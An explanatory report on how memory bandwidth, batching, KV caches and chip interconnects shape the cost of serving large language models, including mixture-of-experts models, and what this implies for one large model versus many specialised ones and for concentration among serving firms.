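# Memory bandwidth limits and the choice between one large AI model and many specialised ones

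## What memory bandwidth is, and what "one model or many" can mean

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. It often limits how fast AI systems run, because the chips that run large AI models can multiply numbers hundreds of times faster than they can fetch them. The links between chips are slower still.

These limits affect whether hardware favours one giant model that does everything, many copies of one model, or many smaller models that each do a narrow range of work. Forecasters and regulators of AI both face this question, and a regulator inspecting AI systems has a different job in each case. The question is hard to answer as it stands, partly because the arithmetic is unfamiliar and partly because "one" and "many" have several meanings, and an argument that holds for one meaning can fail for another.

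### How a language model runs on a chip

A language model is a very large collection of learned numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a stack of layers. It reads and writes text in tokens, each about a word or part of one. To produce a token, the chip turns the latest token into a list of numbers, multiplies that list by the parameters of the first layer, passes the result to the second layer, and so on. The last layer produces a score for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and starts the process again.

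The parameters are far too large to store beside the arithmetic units, so they sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that manufacturers place next to the processor. The chip reads in one layer's parameters, multiplies, and overwrites them with the next layer's. It then reads all the parameters again for the next token. HBM is much faster than ordinary server memory. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, put a 48-gigabyte stack of the latest generation at about 1,638 gigabytes per second (GB/s), against 51 GB/s for an ordinary 64-gigabyte server memory module. HBM is also expensive, and NVIDIA's newest chip has only eight stacks.

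One chip is enough to show the problem. NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, rates its H100 at 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s, thousands of GB/s) of memory bandwidth and 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The second number needs halving. It assumes "sparsity", a technique that skips multiplications by zero, and in a footnote to the datasheet NVIDIA puts the speed without it at half, which is 1,979 trillion, or about 2 × 10¹⁵. (Anyone who meets 3 × 10¹⁵ for the H100 is probably looking at the plug-in card version, again with sparsity, and that card reads only 2 TB/s.)

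Now suppose the H100 runs a model of 70 billion parameters at one byte each, for a single user. The model takes up 70 of the chip's 80 gigabytes. For every token:

- fetching the parameters takes 70 GB ÷ 3,350 GB/s = 0.021 seconds, or 21 milliseconds;
- the arithmetic, one multiplication and one addition per parameter, takes 140 billion ÷ 1,979 trillion per second = 0.00007 seconds, or 0.07 milliseconds.

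Fetching and arithmetic can overlap, so the time per token is roughly the longer of the two. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, uses the same simplification in *Is a compute crunch coming?* The chip generates about 48 tokens a second, and its arithmetic units are busy about a third of one percent of the time. A chip with twice the arithmetic speed and the same memory would generate tokens no faster.

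Processors can do arithmetic faster than memory can supply data, so they sit idle until data arrive. This problem is called the memory wall. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, trace the term to a 1995 paper by William Wulf and Sally McKee. They find that the gap has grown since then. Every two years, peak arithmetic speed tripled while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold.

Gholami and colleagues also ran a test that shows why counting arithmetic can mislead. On an Intel server processor, they timed two older models with nearly the same design: BERT-Base, which takes in a whole passage at once, and GPT-2, which writes one token after another. Both needed about the same amount of arithmetic, but GPT-2 took much longer because it accessed memory far more often. The test used small models and one sequence at a time, and they note that the result may not hold when a system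 handles many sequences together.

Serving a modern model involves both kinds of work. In prefill, the chip reads the user's whole prompt at once; in decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. If the prompt has 1,000 tokens, the H100 in the example still fetches the 70 gigabytes of parameters only once, in 21 milliseconds, but it has to multiply every parameter for each of the 1,000 tokens. That takes about 71 milliseconds, so arithmetic is now slower than fetching. In decode, fetching is the slower step again because each fetch serves only one new token. Ma and Patterson describe the same split and say that operators often run prefill and decode on different servers. According to a Princeton University lecture, DeepSeek's R1 model on Microsoft's cloud took about one second for prefill and about 20 milliseconds for each token after that.

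Decode also has to read a stored record of the conversation, called the KV cache (for "key" and "value", the two kinds of entry in it). Each new token depends on everything earlier in the conversation, and the cache avoids recomputing all of that at every step. Prefill creates the cache, and each decode step re-reads it and adds to it. The cache belongs to one user, grows with the conversation, and takes up memory space and bandwidth that the parameters also need.

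Operators use the chip's idle arithmetic capacity by batching. The chip fetches a layer's parameters once and applies them to the next token of many users' sequences. The number of sequences in one pass is the batch size. With a batch of ten, the H100 in the example reads the same 70 gigabytes but produces ten tokens instead of one, and the arithmetic still takes only 0.7 milliseconds. It must still read each sequence's KV cache separately, but the gain is very large. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2026 lecture that serving without batches can cost a thousand times as much.

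Pope's lecture also explains where a figure like 20 milliseconds comes from. An operator will usually fill the memory with parameters and caches, and has no reason to read any of it twice in one step, so a step naturally lasts as long as one complete read of the memory. That takes 24 milliseconds on the H100 (80 GB ÷ 3,350 GB/s) and 15 milliseconds on Rubin, NVIDIA's newest chip (288 GB ÷ 19,200 GB/s).

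### From one chip to several data centres

Many models do not fit in one chip's memory, and training takes far more memory than serving. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) calculates the memory needed to train a 535-billion-parameter model from the research group Open Athena. Training software stores several versions of each parameter and running statistics about it, which take 16 bytes per parameter, or about 8.6 terabytes in total. An NVIDIA B200 chip has about 0.2 terabytes, so storing this data takes 44 chips, not counting working data. Those chips also have to exchange results constantly.

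How fast they can do so depends on how far apart they are. The first three rows below use NVIDIA's figures for its Vera Rubin racks, which are now in full production. The last comes from a Google DeepMind experiment reported in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026). The right-hand column shows how long each connection would take to move the example model's 70 gigabytes.

| Rung | Rough speed | Time for 70 GB |
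|---|---|---|
| A chip and its own memory | 19.2 TB/s per chip | 4 milliseconds |
| Chips in one rack (the scale-up domain) | 3 TB/s per chip | 23 milliseconds |
| Racks in one data centre (the scale-out network) | 0.45 TB/s per chip | 160 milliseconds |
| Data centres in different regions, over ordinary capacity | 2–5 gigabits per second | 2–5 minutes |

The scale-up domain is the group of chips that share the fastest links, here 72 chips. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), an account of Meta's largest computing site, describes such a group as acting like a single accelerator. The scale-out network connects these groups. In Blackwell, the previous generation of racks, bandwidth also falls with each step away from the chip. StorageReview lists about 8 TB/s to memory, 1.8 TB/s within the rack and 800 gigabits per second out of it. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes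 data centres that join hundreds of thousands of Blackwell chips in a single network with these bandwidths.

Quoted speeds are easy to misread for two reasons. Vendors usually add up both directions when they quote a link's speed, so a one-way transfer can take twice as long as the table suggests. Also, memory speeds are quoted in bytes but network speeds mostly in bits, and there are eight bits to a byte, so the 800 gigabits per second in the Blackwell figure is 0.1 TB/s. StorageReview's comparison mistakenly gives Rubin's link out of the rack as 1.6 terabytes per second, when 1.6 terabits would be much closer to NVIDIA's own number.

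The slowest connections, those between sites, vary most in bandwidth because it depends on what a company has paid for. An office-grade internet line carries about 10 gigabits per second, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, while the MAREA cable under the Atlantic carries 200 terabits per second. That is 25 TB/s, only a little more than one Rubin chip reads from its own memory. Companies that need more can lay their own fibre, as Microsoft has done between its sites.

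### Four questions inside "one or many"

Whether an AI system is "monolithic" or "distributed" involves at least four separate questions, though people use the words as if they were two ends of one scale. Hardware limits affect each question differently.

The most basic is the number of sets of parameters. A specialised model is a separately stored model, usually smaller, that its developer trained or tuned for a narrow range of work. A product that passes a request from one such model to another has several sets. Developers now commonly run multiple models in parallel and chain calls between them, as NVIDIA (2026) observed in October.

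A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is one model with one set of parameters, though it is often miscounted as many. Each layer holds many small sub-networks, called experts, and a learned component called a router sends each token to a few of them. Wojdyla's model has 535 billion parameters, but only about 23 billion (4%) are active, meaning that they process any given token. An expert is a fragment of a layer rather than a complete model specialised in a subject such as law or chemistry. It cannot answer a question by itself, it is trained in the same run as all the others, and the router chooses experts anew for each token at every such layer. A specialised model may also be an MoE. NVIDIA's *Efficient MoE Training for Biological Foundation Models* (2026) covers models of this kind.

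The number of running copies is separate from the number of models. A copy is a full set of a model's parameters, held in the memory of a group of chips and serving a batch of users. Pope calculated for Patel that one copy of a large MoE, with about 2,000 sequences in a batch and about 64 steps a second, can generate about 128,000 tokens a second. As Pope remembers Google's announcements, its Gemini models handle hundreds of millions of tokens a second worldwide, so traffic on that scale needs a thousand copies or more. (Gemini is a family of models, so these would not all be copies of the same one.) The copies of any one model are identical, so people naturally call them "the model", although no single machine runs it for everybody.

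The number of machines does not determine the number of copies either, because several machines can pool their memory to hold one copy of a model. The same October guide from NVIDIA, for example, is about running frontier-class models across eight of its small DGX Spark computers.

Copies may also run in one serving cluster or in many, under one owner or several. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, so anyone may download its parameters. CoreWeave (2026), a cloud company, listed eleven providers that were serving it on 11 May, including Microsoft's Azure, Cloudflare and Moonshot's own Kimi service. The independent tester Artificial Analysis compares such providers on speed and price. A copy answering one user needs only its parameters and that user's KV cache, so the slow links between clusters hardly matter. Copies of "the same model" may differ slightly,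 because providers may round the parameters differently, and three of the eleven entries are labelled as using 8-bit or 4-bit numbers.

Training can also happen at one site or at many. Meta trained its Muse models, including Muse Wonder, at New Albany in Ohio, where Lee and colleagues describe hundreds of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs, the usual kind of AI chip) in several connected buildings. So Meta has one training site and more than one set of parameters. Google DeepMind did the reverse in an experiment, where Douillard reports that the team trained one model of 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States. The team used low-communication training, in which groups of chips work alone for many steps and rarely exchange updates, so even the slowest connections are fast enough.

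Some cases fall in between. Epoch AI notes that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of distant sites that support one training job. Whether neighbouring buildings count as one site or several is partly a matter of definition, so claims about the number of sites can depend on the definition used.

The answers to these questions vary almost independently. Kimi K2.6 has one set of parameters, but different firms run copies of it on different clusters. Google trained its 12-billion-parameter model at several sites, but the result is one set of parameters that one company holds. People typically go wrong by assuming that the answer to one question also answers another. Someone who reads that a laboratory trained a model across four regions may conclude that power over AI is dispersing, when they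 have learned only that the chips were far apart. Someone who hears that a thousand copies are running may imagine a thousand different systems, although a flaw in the shared parameters will appear in every copy.

### What the analyst has to judge

The useful question is whether, for a given amount of traffic and given chips, it costs less to serve everyone from one large set of parameters or from several smaller ones. Memory bandwidth can favour either choice. Users in a batch share each fetch of the parameters, so dividing the same users among ten specialised models leaves each model with a smaller batch and each user with a larger share of the fetch. But a smaller model has fewer bytes to fetch, and may fit on one chip, which avoids the slower links between chips. If there are enough users to fill every specialised model's batch, the large model loses most of its advantage from sharing.

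An analyst first works out how many users one large model needs to keep its arithmetic units busy, and then whether the model fits inside one rack or has to use the slower network beyond it. A fair comparison with several specialised models on the same hardware needs both answers. These results all depend on today's ratio of arithmetic to memory, so the analyst then checks how that ratio is changing. Training needs a separate judgement because the links between data centres matter most there.

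The policy questions, which come last, are where to monitor AI systems and what the rules should measure. Many rules measure only arithmetic. A compute threshold is an amount of arithmetic, in a training run or a cluster, above which a rule applies. US export controls rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the numbers. For the H100 that is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, so a chip with the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and half its memory bandwidth would have the same TPP, but it would write the single user's answer in the example above at 24 tokens a second instead of 48.

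## Working out how many users one large model needs

The time a server takes for one decode step determines how fast each user sees text and what a token costs. An analyst can estimate it from two times:

- memory time = (bytes in all the parameters + batch size × bytes in one user's KV cache) ÷ memory bandwidth
- arithmetic time = batch size × operations per token ÷ operations per second

As in the single-chip example, the step lasts about as long as the longer of the two times. Each user gets 1 ÷ step time tokens per second, and the server produces batch size ÷ step time tokens per second in total. Each token costs the server's rent for one step divided by the batch size.

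A "user" in these calculations is a sequence that the server is currently extending. A programmer running five agents counts as five users, while a person reading a finished answer doesn't count.

### Twenty chips and one user

Take a model of 1.6 trillion parameters at one byte each. Twenty H100s have just enough memory for it (20 × 80 GB = 1,600 GB), and an operator can put a twentieth of every layer on each chip, so that all twenty work on the same token at once. Suppose, in round figures, that each chip reads 3 TB/s and does 3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Then one step for one user looks like this:

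- reading 1.6 TB at 60 TB/s takes 27 milliseconds;
- doing 3.2 trillion operations at 6 × 10¹⁶ a second takes 0.05 milliseconds.

The arithmetic units work for 0.2% of the step. With NVIDIA's own H100 figures, without sparsity, the memory reads take 24 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.08, so the share is 0.3%. The 70-billion-parameter model on a single H100 gave the same 0.3%, because both times grow in proportion to the number of parameters and the size of the model cancels out.

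With 100 users in the batch, the read still takes 24 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 8, so the arithmetic units are busy about a third of the time. (This leaves out the KV caches, for which the twenty chips have no room at all. A real server would need more chips.)

### The batch size at which arithmetic catches up

Each extra user adds arithmetic but reuses the same fetch of the parameters, so at some batch size the two times meet. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, derives that batch size for the simplest case: a model that uses all its parameters for every token, with conversations so short that the KV cache hardly matters. Write N for the number of parameters, p for the bytes in each, W for the memory bandwidth, C for the operations per second and b for the batch size. The times are equal when

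p × N ÷ W = 2 × N × b ÷ C

and N cancels, which leaves

b = p × C ÷ (2 × W)

For an H100 and one-byte parameters, that is 1,979 ÷ (2 × 3.35), or about 295 users. Up to that number, each extra user makes tokens cheaper without slowing anyone's answer. Further users slow everyone's answers without making tokens any cheaper, so Erdil recommends sending them to another copy of the model.

A mixture of experts needs a bigger batch. The chip multiplies only the active parameters for each token, but it has to fetch every expert because a large batch contains tokens bound for all of them. The break-even batch therefore grows by the ratio of total to active parameters. Pope told Patel that it is roughly 300 × total ÷ active. Patel has invested in Pope's chip company, so both have a stake in the subject, but the 300 can be checked against hardware figures. A Blackwell rack does 360 × 10¹⁵ four-bit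 multiplications a second and reads 576 TB/s. At half a byte per parameter, that is about 312 multiplications for each parameter read.

Pope's example of the rule needs correcting. Pope said that DeepSeek activates 32 of its 256 experts, a ratio of 8, which gave a batch of a little over 2,000. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each token uses 8 of the 256 experts, plus one more that all tokens share. The ratio is therefore 32, which Pope seems to have mistaken for the number of active experts. The expert ratio is also the wrong one to use, because every token uses the parameters outside the experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active, a ratio of about 18, which gives a batch of 5,400. Pope advises doubling or tripling the result in practice, since real chips fall short of their rated speeds.

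DeepSeek's description of its own servers fits the corrected figure fairly well. DeepSeek decodes on groups of 320 chips, each holding one expert, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says each expert usually receives at most 256 tokens per batch. That is slightly below the roughly 300 uses per fetch that the chip needs, and DeepSeek finds that memory access is the bottleneck at this stage. If tokens spread evenly, each expert receives one in 32 of them, so 256 per expert means a batch of about 8,000 users.

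### A trillion-parameter model on one rack

Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate of the world's serving capacity contains the most complete public calculation of this kind. It assumes that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 runs on a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. The model has a trillion parameters stored at half a byte each, of which 32 billion are active. Every request has a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000. The times below cover all 1,000 steps of generating the answer.

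Reading the parameters takes 500 GB ÷ 576 TB/s = 0.868 milliseconds per step, or 868 milliseconds per answer, shared by all users in the batch. Each user's KV cache averages 265 megabytes, and reading it adds about 0.5 milliseconds per answer. Prefilling the prompt takes about 1 millisecond of compute per user.

The article uses two values for the time that decode arithmetic takes per user. It derives 0.3 milliseconds, then puts 0.5 into the formula that produces its result. (It also describes the 0.3 as the time for one decoding step, but it can only be the time for all 1,000.) The two values probably come from assuming different numbers of attention "heads", or parallel look-ups, in each layer. Multiplying by the active parameters takes 64 billion operations per token, or 0.09 milliseconds per answer. The rest of the time goes to attention, the operation that looks up information in the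 KV cache for the new token, and it depends on the number of heads. With 61 layers and 512 stored numbers per token in each layer, which also reproduce Epoch's 265 megabytes, the total is 0.47 milliseconds for 128 heads and 0.28 for 64. DeepSeek-V3, whose attention design Kimi shares, has 128 heads.

Epoch then assumes that the operator uses chunked prefill, in which the arithmetic units work on the next users' prompts while they wait for memory during decode. Only the total time for each kind of work then matters. For B users, arithmetic takes 1.5 × B milliseconds and memory takes 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds. The two are equal at about 870 users, or about 1,090 with 0.3 in place of 0.5.

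That discrepancy is much smaller than the gap between Epoch's answer and Pope's. Pope's rule, applied to Kimi, gives 312 × 1,000 ÷ 32, or about 9,800 users, which is eleven times Epoch's answer. Each calculation is correct for the items it includes, and adding Epoch's items to Pope's calculation one at a time shows how each changes the answer.

| What the calculation counts | Arithmetic per answer | Memory time per answer | Break-even batch |
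|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, parameters only (Pope) | 0.09 ms per user | 868 ms | 9,800 |
| Attention arithmetic as well | 0.5 ms per user | 868 ms | 1,700 |
| KV-cache reads as well | 0.5 ms per user | 868 ms + 0.5 ms per user | none |
| Prefill as well (Epoch) | 1.5 ms per user | 869 ms + 0.5 ms per user | 870 |

In the third row, the two times grow at the same rate, so arithmetic time never catches up with memory time. Processing prompts brings the number down to 870 because it uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. Many operators run prefill on separate servers, so the third row describes their decode servers. These stay limited by memory at every batch size, though a bigger batch still makes each token cheaper.

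### What happens on real machines

The calculations so far assume that chips run at their rated speeds. Epoch AI compared its theoretical model with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture, and found that the theory overestimated performance five-fold on average, though by less for the busiest servers. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and only 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, and lost another 5 milliseconds on every step. The 30% figure probably understates the bandwidth the memory achieves, because it also includes the time chips spend exchanging data with one another, which the theoretical model leaves out.

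The break-even of 870 users does not include this adjustment. With the two percentages in the same formula, the arithmetic takes about 2.3 milliseconds per user, the memory time is about 2,900 milliseconds plus 1.7 per user, and the break-even rises to roughly 4,500 users. The 5 milliseconds also raise the break-even, since they are a fixed amount of time that more users can share.

Speculative decoding pushes the other way. A small "draft" model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model then checks all the guesses in one step, for one read of its parameters. A rule for accepting and rejecting guesses ensures that the text follows the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. Erdil gives the average yield per step as (1 − a^g) ÷ (1 − a), where a is the chance that the large model accepts a guess and g is the number of guesses. With an 80% chance and five guesses,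 one read yields about 3.4 tokens. Erdil estimates that the technique doubles the speed of a 405-billion-parameter model at a given cost. Epoch puts the gain in decode at three-fold and the gain over a whole request, where prefill gets no help, at 1.6 to 2 times. (By a strict count such a server holds two sets of parameters, although its users get only the large model's answers.)

Cutting the memory time of decode to a third lowers the adjusted break-even from 4,500 users to about 550. A careful estimate for one model on one rack can therefore range from a few hundred users to several thousand, depending on how the operator runs it. An analyst should quote the range and be suspicious of any single number given without a description of the requests.

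A rack can also hold far more users than it needs. After its adjustments, Epoch expects one of these racks to produce about 400,000 tokens a second. It treats 35 tokens a second as the slowest speed users will accept, and at that speed one rack would serve about 11,400 users at once.

Measured gains from batching are large, though smaller than the theory allows. The biggest improvement in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) was a 126.7-fold increase in output from continuous batching, in which new requests join the batch as soon as others finish.

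### Paying for speed

Operators often run batches well below the break-even size because some customers pay for speed. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), a benchmark from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, compares the choice to one between a bus, which is slow but cheap per passenger, and a race car, which is fast but expensive per passenger. Coding tools sell both kinds of service. Dwarkesh Patel (not the Patel of *InferenceX v2*) began his conversation with Pope by asking why some of these tools charge six times the price for 2.5 times the speed, and Pope's answer was mostly batch size. Waiting for a batch to fill is hardly a problem. In Pope's example, a batch starts every 20 milliseconds, full or not, so a request that has just missed one gets its token at most 40 milliseconds later.

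Erdil worked out which settings an operator would choose if customers valued speed about as much as market prices suggest. For DeepSeek-V3, the operator would use 54 H100s and a batch of 247, giving each user 116 tokens a second. That batch is a small fraction of the 5,400 needed to keep the arithmetic units fully busy. Part of the reason is that each extra user adds traffic between chips, and users cannot share this traffic.

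That traffic also changes what limits speed. An operator can shorten the memory read by spreading the model over more chips, but the chips have to stop and combine their results several times in each layer, and the pause grows with the number of chips. Past some point an extra chip costs more time than it saves. Erdil finds two rules of thumb for short conversations at that point:

- The speed of a model that uses all its parameters falls with the square root of its size. Google's PaLM models, at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at best. Starting from the smallest, the square-root rule predicts 11 and 33.
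- Doubling memory bandwidth alone shortens the time per token by only about 20%. Chips from the company Groq have up to 80 TB/s of bandwidth, some 24 times the H100's, and yet the fastest service on NVIDIA chips was only two to three times slower.

The second rule applies when an operator has plenty of chips and wants the highest possible speed for each user. Delays between the chips then matter more than memory bandwidth, which is still the limit for a single chip and the main reason tokens are expensive in small batches. Under the square-root rule, a specialised model a tenth of the size runs only about three times as fast.

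API prices are consistent with this. Pope recalls seeing output tokens priced at three to five times input tokens. Erdil independently estimates that prefill uses the arithmetic units three to five times as fully as decode does at speeds customers accept.

### Long conversations

Batching does not reduce the KV cache reads that each request needs. For a prompt of P tokens and an answer of A tokens, *SnowballCost* (2026) counts P × A + A² ÷ 2 reads of a stored token in total. With a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, that is 8.5 million reads, or 8,500 for each new token. With the same prompt and a 32,000-token answer, which reasoning models can produce, the total is 768 million, or 24,000 for each new token. In the paper's measurements, output rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous requests when answers were short. With 32,000-token answers, the gain from batching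 was only 22.5-fold on one popular serving program and 18.8-fold on another.

Caches also take up memory. To plan its servers, *ShuntServe* (2026) calculates the largest batch that fits by dividing the memory left after parameters and working data by the size of one user's cache at its full length. For Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model with a conventional kind of attention, Erdil puts the cache at 360 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs 36 GB. The parameters take 244 GB, which leaves room on eight H100s for only about eleven users with conversations of that length. With seven, the server already spends more time reading caches than reading parameters. Reading the cache alone costs about $6 per million tokens at $2 an hour per chip, and a larger batch does not lower that figure.

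DeepSeek's attention design, which Kimi shares, compresses the cache to about 60 kilobytes per token in Erdil's estimate, a sixth of Mistral's, but needs several times as much arithmetic for attention. In a conventional model, long conversations make memory the limit at any batch size. In a model like DeepSeek's, Erdil finds, arithmetic can become the limit at as little as 10,000 tokens. This explains why Epoch AI found that the break-even batch on the Kimi rack falls from 870 users to 130 when the prompt grows from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens. With longer prompts, fewer users are enough to keep the arithmetic units busy.

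Epoch's figure depends on every request being new, though. An agent working through a long task resends mostly the same text each time, so an operator who has kept the cache can skip most of the prefill. The calculation that lowered the break-even to 130 then mostly stops applying, and the break-even moves back towards the table's third row. Patel recalls that providers charge about a tenth of the normal price for text they already have in cache, which suggests that the saving is real.

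Pope also tried to estimate the cache size of Google's models from their prices. Gemini 3.1 costs 50% more when a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens, and Pope took this as the length at which reading the cache starts to take longer than the arithmetic. Assuming 100 billion active parameters, that implies a cache of under 2 kilobytes per token, compared with about 31 for Kimi. Google may well compress its caches that much, but the parameter count is a guess and companies set prices for many reasons, so this is weak evidence about the hardware.

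### Whether serving has to concentrate in a few firms

Tokens get cheaper as the batch grows, up to the break-even batch, so until then the firm with the most users can undercut everyone else. Beyond that point, a firm adds another copy of the model, and the second copy's tokens cost as much as the first's. Whether serving ends up with very few firms therefore depends on how much traffic it takes to fill one copy.

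Pope's estimate is 128,000 tokens a second, about a thousandth of Gemini's traffic as Pope remembered it. Patel first thought that 2,000 users did not sound like many, then that a thousandth of Gemini is a lot. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) reported about 22 billion tokens a minute through its model APIs, and Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported nearly 32 billion a minute by late October, or about 530 million a second. But these totals probably include the tokens that customers send in, while Pope's figure counts only the tokens that the model writes. Epoch AI adjusts for this in an earlier Google figure of 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products. It assumes eight tokens in for each one out, which means Google's models were writing about 130 million a second. Pope's single copy of the model would write about a thousandth of that.

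The same adjustment to October's API traffic alone gives about 59 million written tokens a second, of which 128,000 is about 0.2%. Using the corrected DeepSeek batch of 5,400 raises the requirement to about 350,000 tokens a second, or 0.6%. The requirement is below 1% of Google's traffic under all of these assumptions, and the percentage falls as traffic grows.

Suppose a copy needs 2,000 users at every moment and a typical customer has an answer in progress for ten minutes a day. If demand were perfectly even, 288,000 customers would be enough. Because demand drops at night and jumps at busy hours, a provider might want a million. A medium-sized company could attract that many customers, but it is far more than a hobbyist could.

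The staff of some companies could keep several copies of a large model busy. Epoch cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. At 25 input tokens per output token, that is roughly 900,000 output tokens a second. Epoch's capacity figures for requests with that ratio imply about 125,000 output tokens a second per rack, so Meta's employees would keep about seven racks busy if they all used a model like Kimi K2.6.

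The market for open-weight models points the same way. Eleven providers were serving Kimi K2.6 in May. Patel and colleagues list many providers that sell access to DeepSeek's R1, with the middle of the pack running at about 35 tokens a second per user. If batching kept rewarding size without limit, it would be hard to explain why so many sellers survive. (Some may be losing money, so this evidence is suggestive only.)

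Batched serving is expensive per token when traffic is low. In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) ran three fairly small models on rented H100s and varied the number of requests per second. One of them, Mixtral 8x7B, ran on two chips costing $13.96 an hour in total. With one request a second and 256 tokens per answer, the server writes about 920,000 tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost about $15. At 25 requests a second, they cost $0.87. Across Patil's configurations, a nearly idle server was 17 to 36 times as expensive per token as a full one. Patil's models were far smaller than a frontier model and the requests were synthetic, but the mechanism is the same, and a trillion-parameter model needs much more traffic to avoid the extra cost.

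Batching therefore gives individuals and small organisations an economic reason to use shared services, but dozens of firms can still run those services efficiently. When only one company serves a frontier model, it is usually because that company has not released the parameters. The threshold applies to each model, however. A firm with demand for a million tokens a second can fill about eight copies at Pope's rate, so it can keep at most eight different models of that size busy.

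### Two mistakes that change the answer

People often mistakenly use active parameters to calculate memory time, because they are the right number for calculating compute time. For Kimi K2.6, this means counting 16 GB read per step instead of 500 GB, which gives a parameter-only break-even of about 300 users instead of 9,800. The mistake makes a huge mixture-of-experts model seem as easy to fill with users as a small model.

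The mistake is harmless only for a tiny batch, where few experts have any work. Erdil gives the share of the experts' parameters that the chips must read as 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b, where s is the ratio of all experts to active ones and b is the batch size. With DeepSeek's ratio of 32, the chips must read 3% of them for one user, 64% for 32 users, and 96% for 100 users. Once the batch is full, active parameters do determine the cost, which is consistent with Patil's finding that they predicted a model's cost at full load better than its total parameters did. But the number of users the operator needs still depends on the total parameter count.

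The other common mistake is to leave out the KV cache. This matters little for short chats, but it can make estimates badly wrong for agents that work with long documents. For Mistral Large 2 with conversations of 100,000 tokens, cost under the parameter-only formula falls until the batch reaches 295 users, when reading the parameters costs about $0.14 per million tokens. Those 295 users would need more than 10 TB of caches, and reading those caches would cost about $6 per million tokens, some forty times as much.

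## Splitting a large model across chips and racks

The estimate for Kimi K2.6 treated a rack of 72 chips as one machine reading a trillion parameters. That works only if the chips can exchange intermediate results quickly, and a mixture-of-experts model requires them to exchange many of these results. The speed of the links between chips therefore affects how large a model can usefully be, no matter how many users it has.

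### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

Each layer of a language model runs attention and then processes each token separately in a second block of parameters. In an ordinary ("dense") model, every token goes through the whole block. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that block with many experts.

A.X K2, a Korean government-backed model, makes a convenient example because its dimensions are public and close to DeepSeek-V3's. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), it has 61 layers and 256 experts to a layer. A token enters a layer as a list of 7,168 numbers, and then:

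1. The router multiplies the list by a small table of its own, which gives one score for each of the 256 experts.
2. The software keeps the eight highest scores and rescales them to add up to one. (If it kept only two, with scores of 0.6 and 0.2, they would become 0.75 and 0.25.)
3. Each of the eight chosen experts multiplies the list by its own parameters and returns a new list of the same length.
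4. The layer adds up the eight results, each weighted by its rescaled score, and adds the output of one "shared" expert that processes every token.

Sul, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Kittens*, write the same operation as

output = f_shared(x) + Σ (sᵢ ÷ Σ sⱼ) × fᵢ(x)

where x is the token's list, fᵢ is what expert i does to it, sᵢ is that expert's score, and both sums cover only the chosen experts.

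Each A.X K2 expert consists of three tables of 7,168 × 2,048 numbers, or 44 million parameters. The 256 experts in a layer hold about 11 billion parameters, and a token uses nine of the experts, or 0.4 billion parameters. Across all layers, the experts hold nearly all of the model's 688 billion parameters but only about 24 billion of the 33 billion parameters active for each token. The rest are mostly in attention, which every token uses.

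### What the experts specialise in

Evidence on what individual experts learn goes against the idea, suggested by the name, that a mixture of experts has one expert for medicine and another for law. If experts were divided this way, the model would in effect be a collection of specialised models, even though developers train it in one run and store it as one set of parameters.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, tested whether each expert specialises in a single subject in two small open models, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. For every expert in one late layer, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would pick it and sorted them by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert in a single subject should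 have all 20 features in one cluster, while 20 features picked at random would land in about 16.6 clusters. The experts averaged 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, which is closer to random than to a single subject, although each expert's features still have some common theme.

They suggest two reasons. An expert can handle two unrelated topics with the same parameters because the topics rarely come up together and so seldom interfere. Training also pushes routers to spread tokens evenly, since without such pressure a model tends to use a few favourite experts and leave the others undertrained. When a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, spreading it evenly means sending each subject to many experts. (This second reason is weaker for models trained with very large batches.)

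*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds more order among the experts. Those in early layers join pieces of words together, those in middle layers handle syntax, and some in later layers look much like subject experts. One OLMoE expert responds to patent and legal citations, though that is a much narrower job than knowing law. The two papers disagree about how orderly the experts are, but neither finds that most of them match a field a person could work in.

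DeepSeek's latest design is further evidence that the division of labour among experts can be quite arbitrary. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models whose first few layers use a fixed formula to pick experts from the token's ID number, so the same word fragment goes to the same experts whether it appears in a recipe or a contract.

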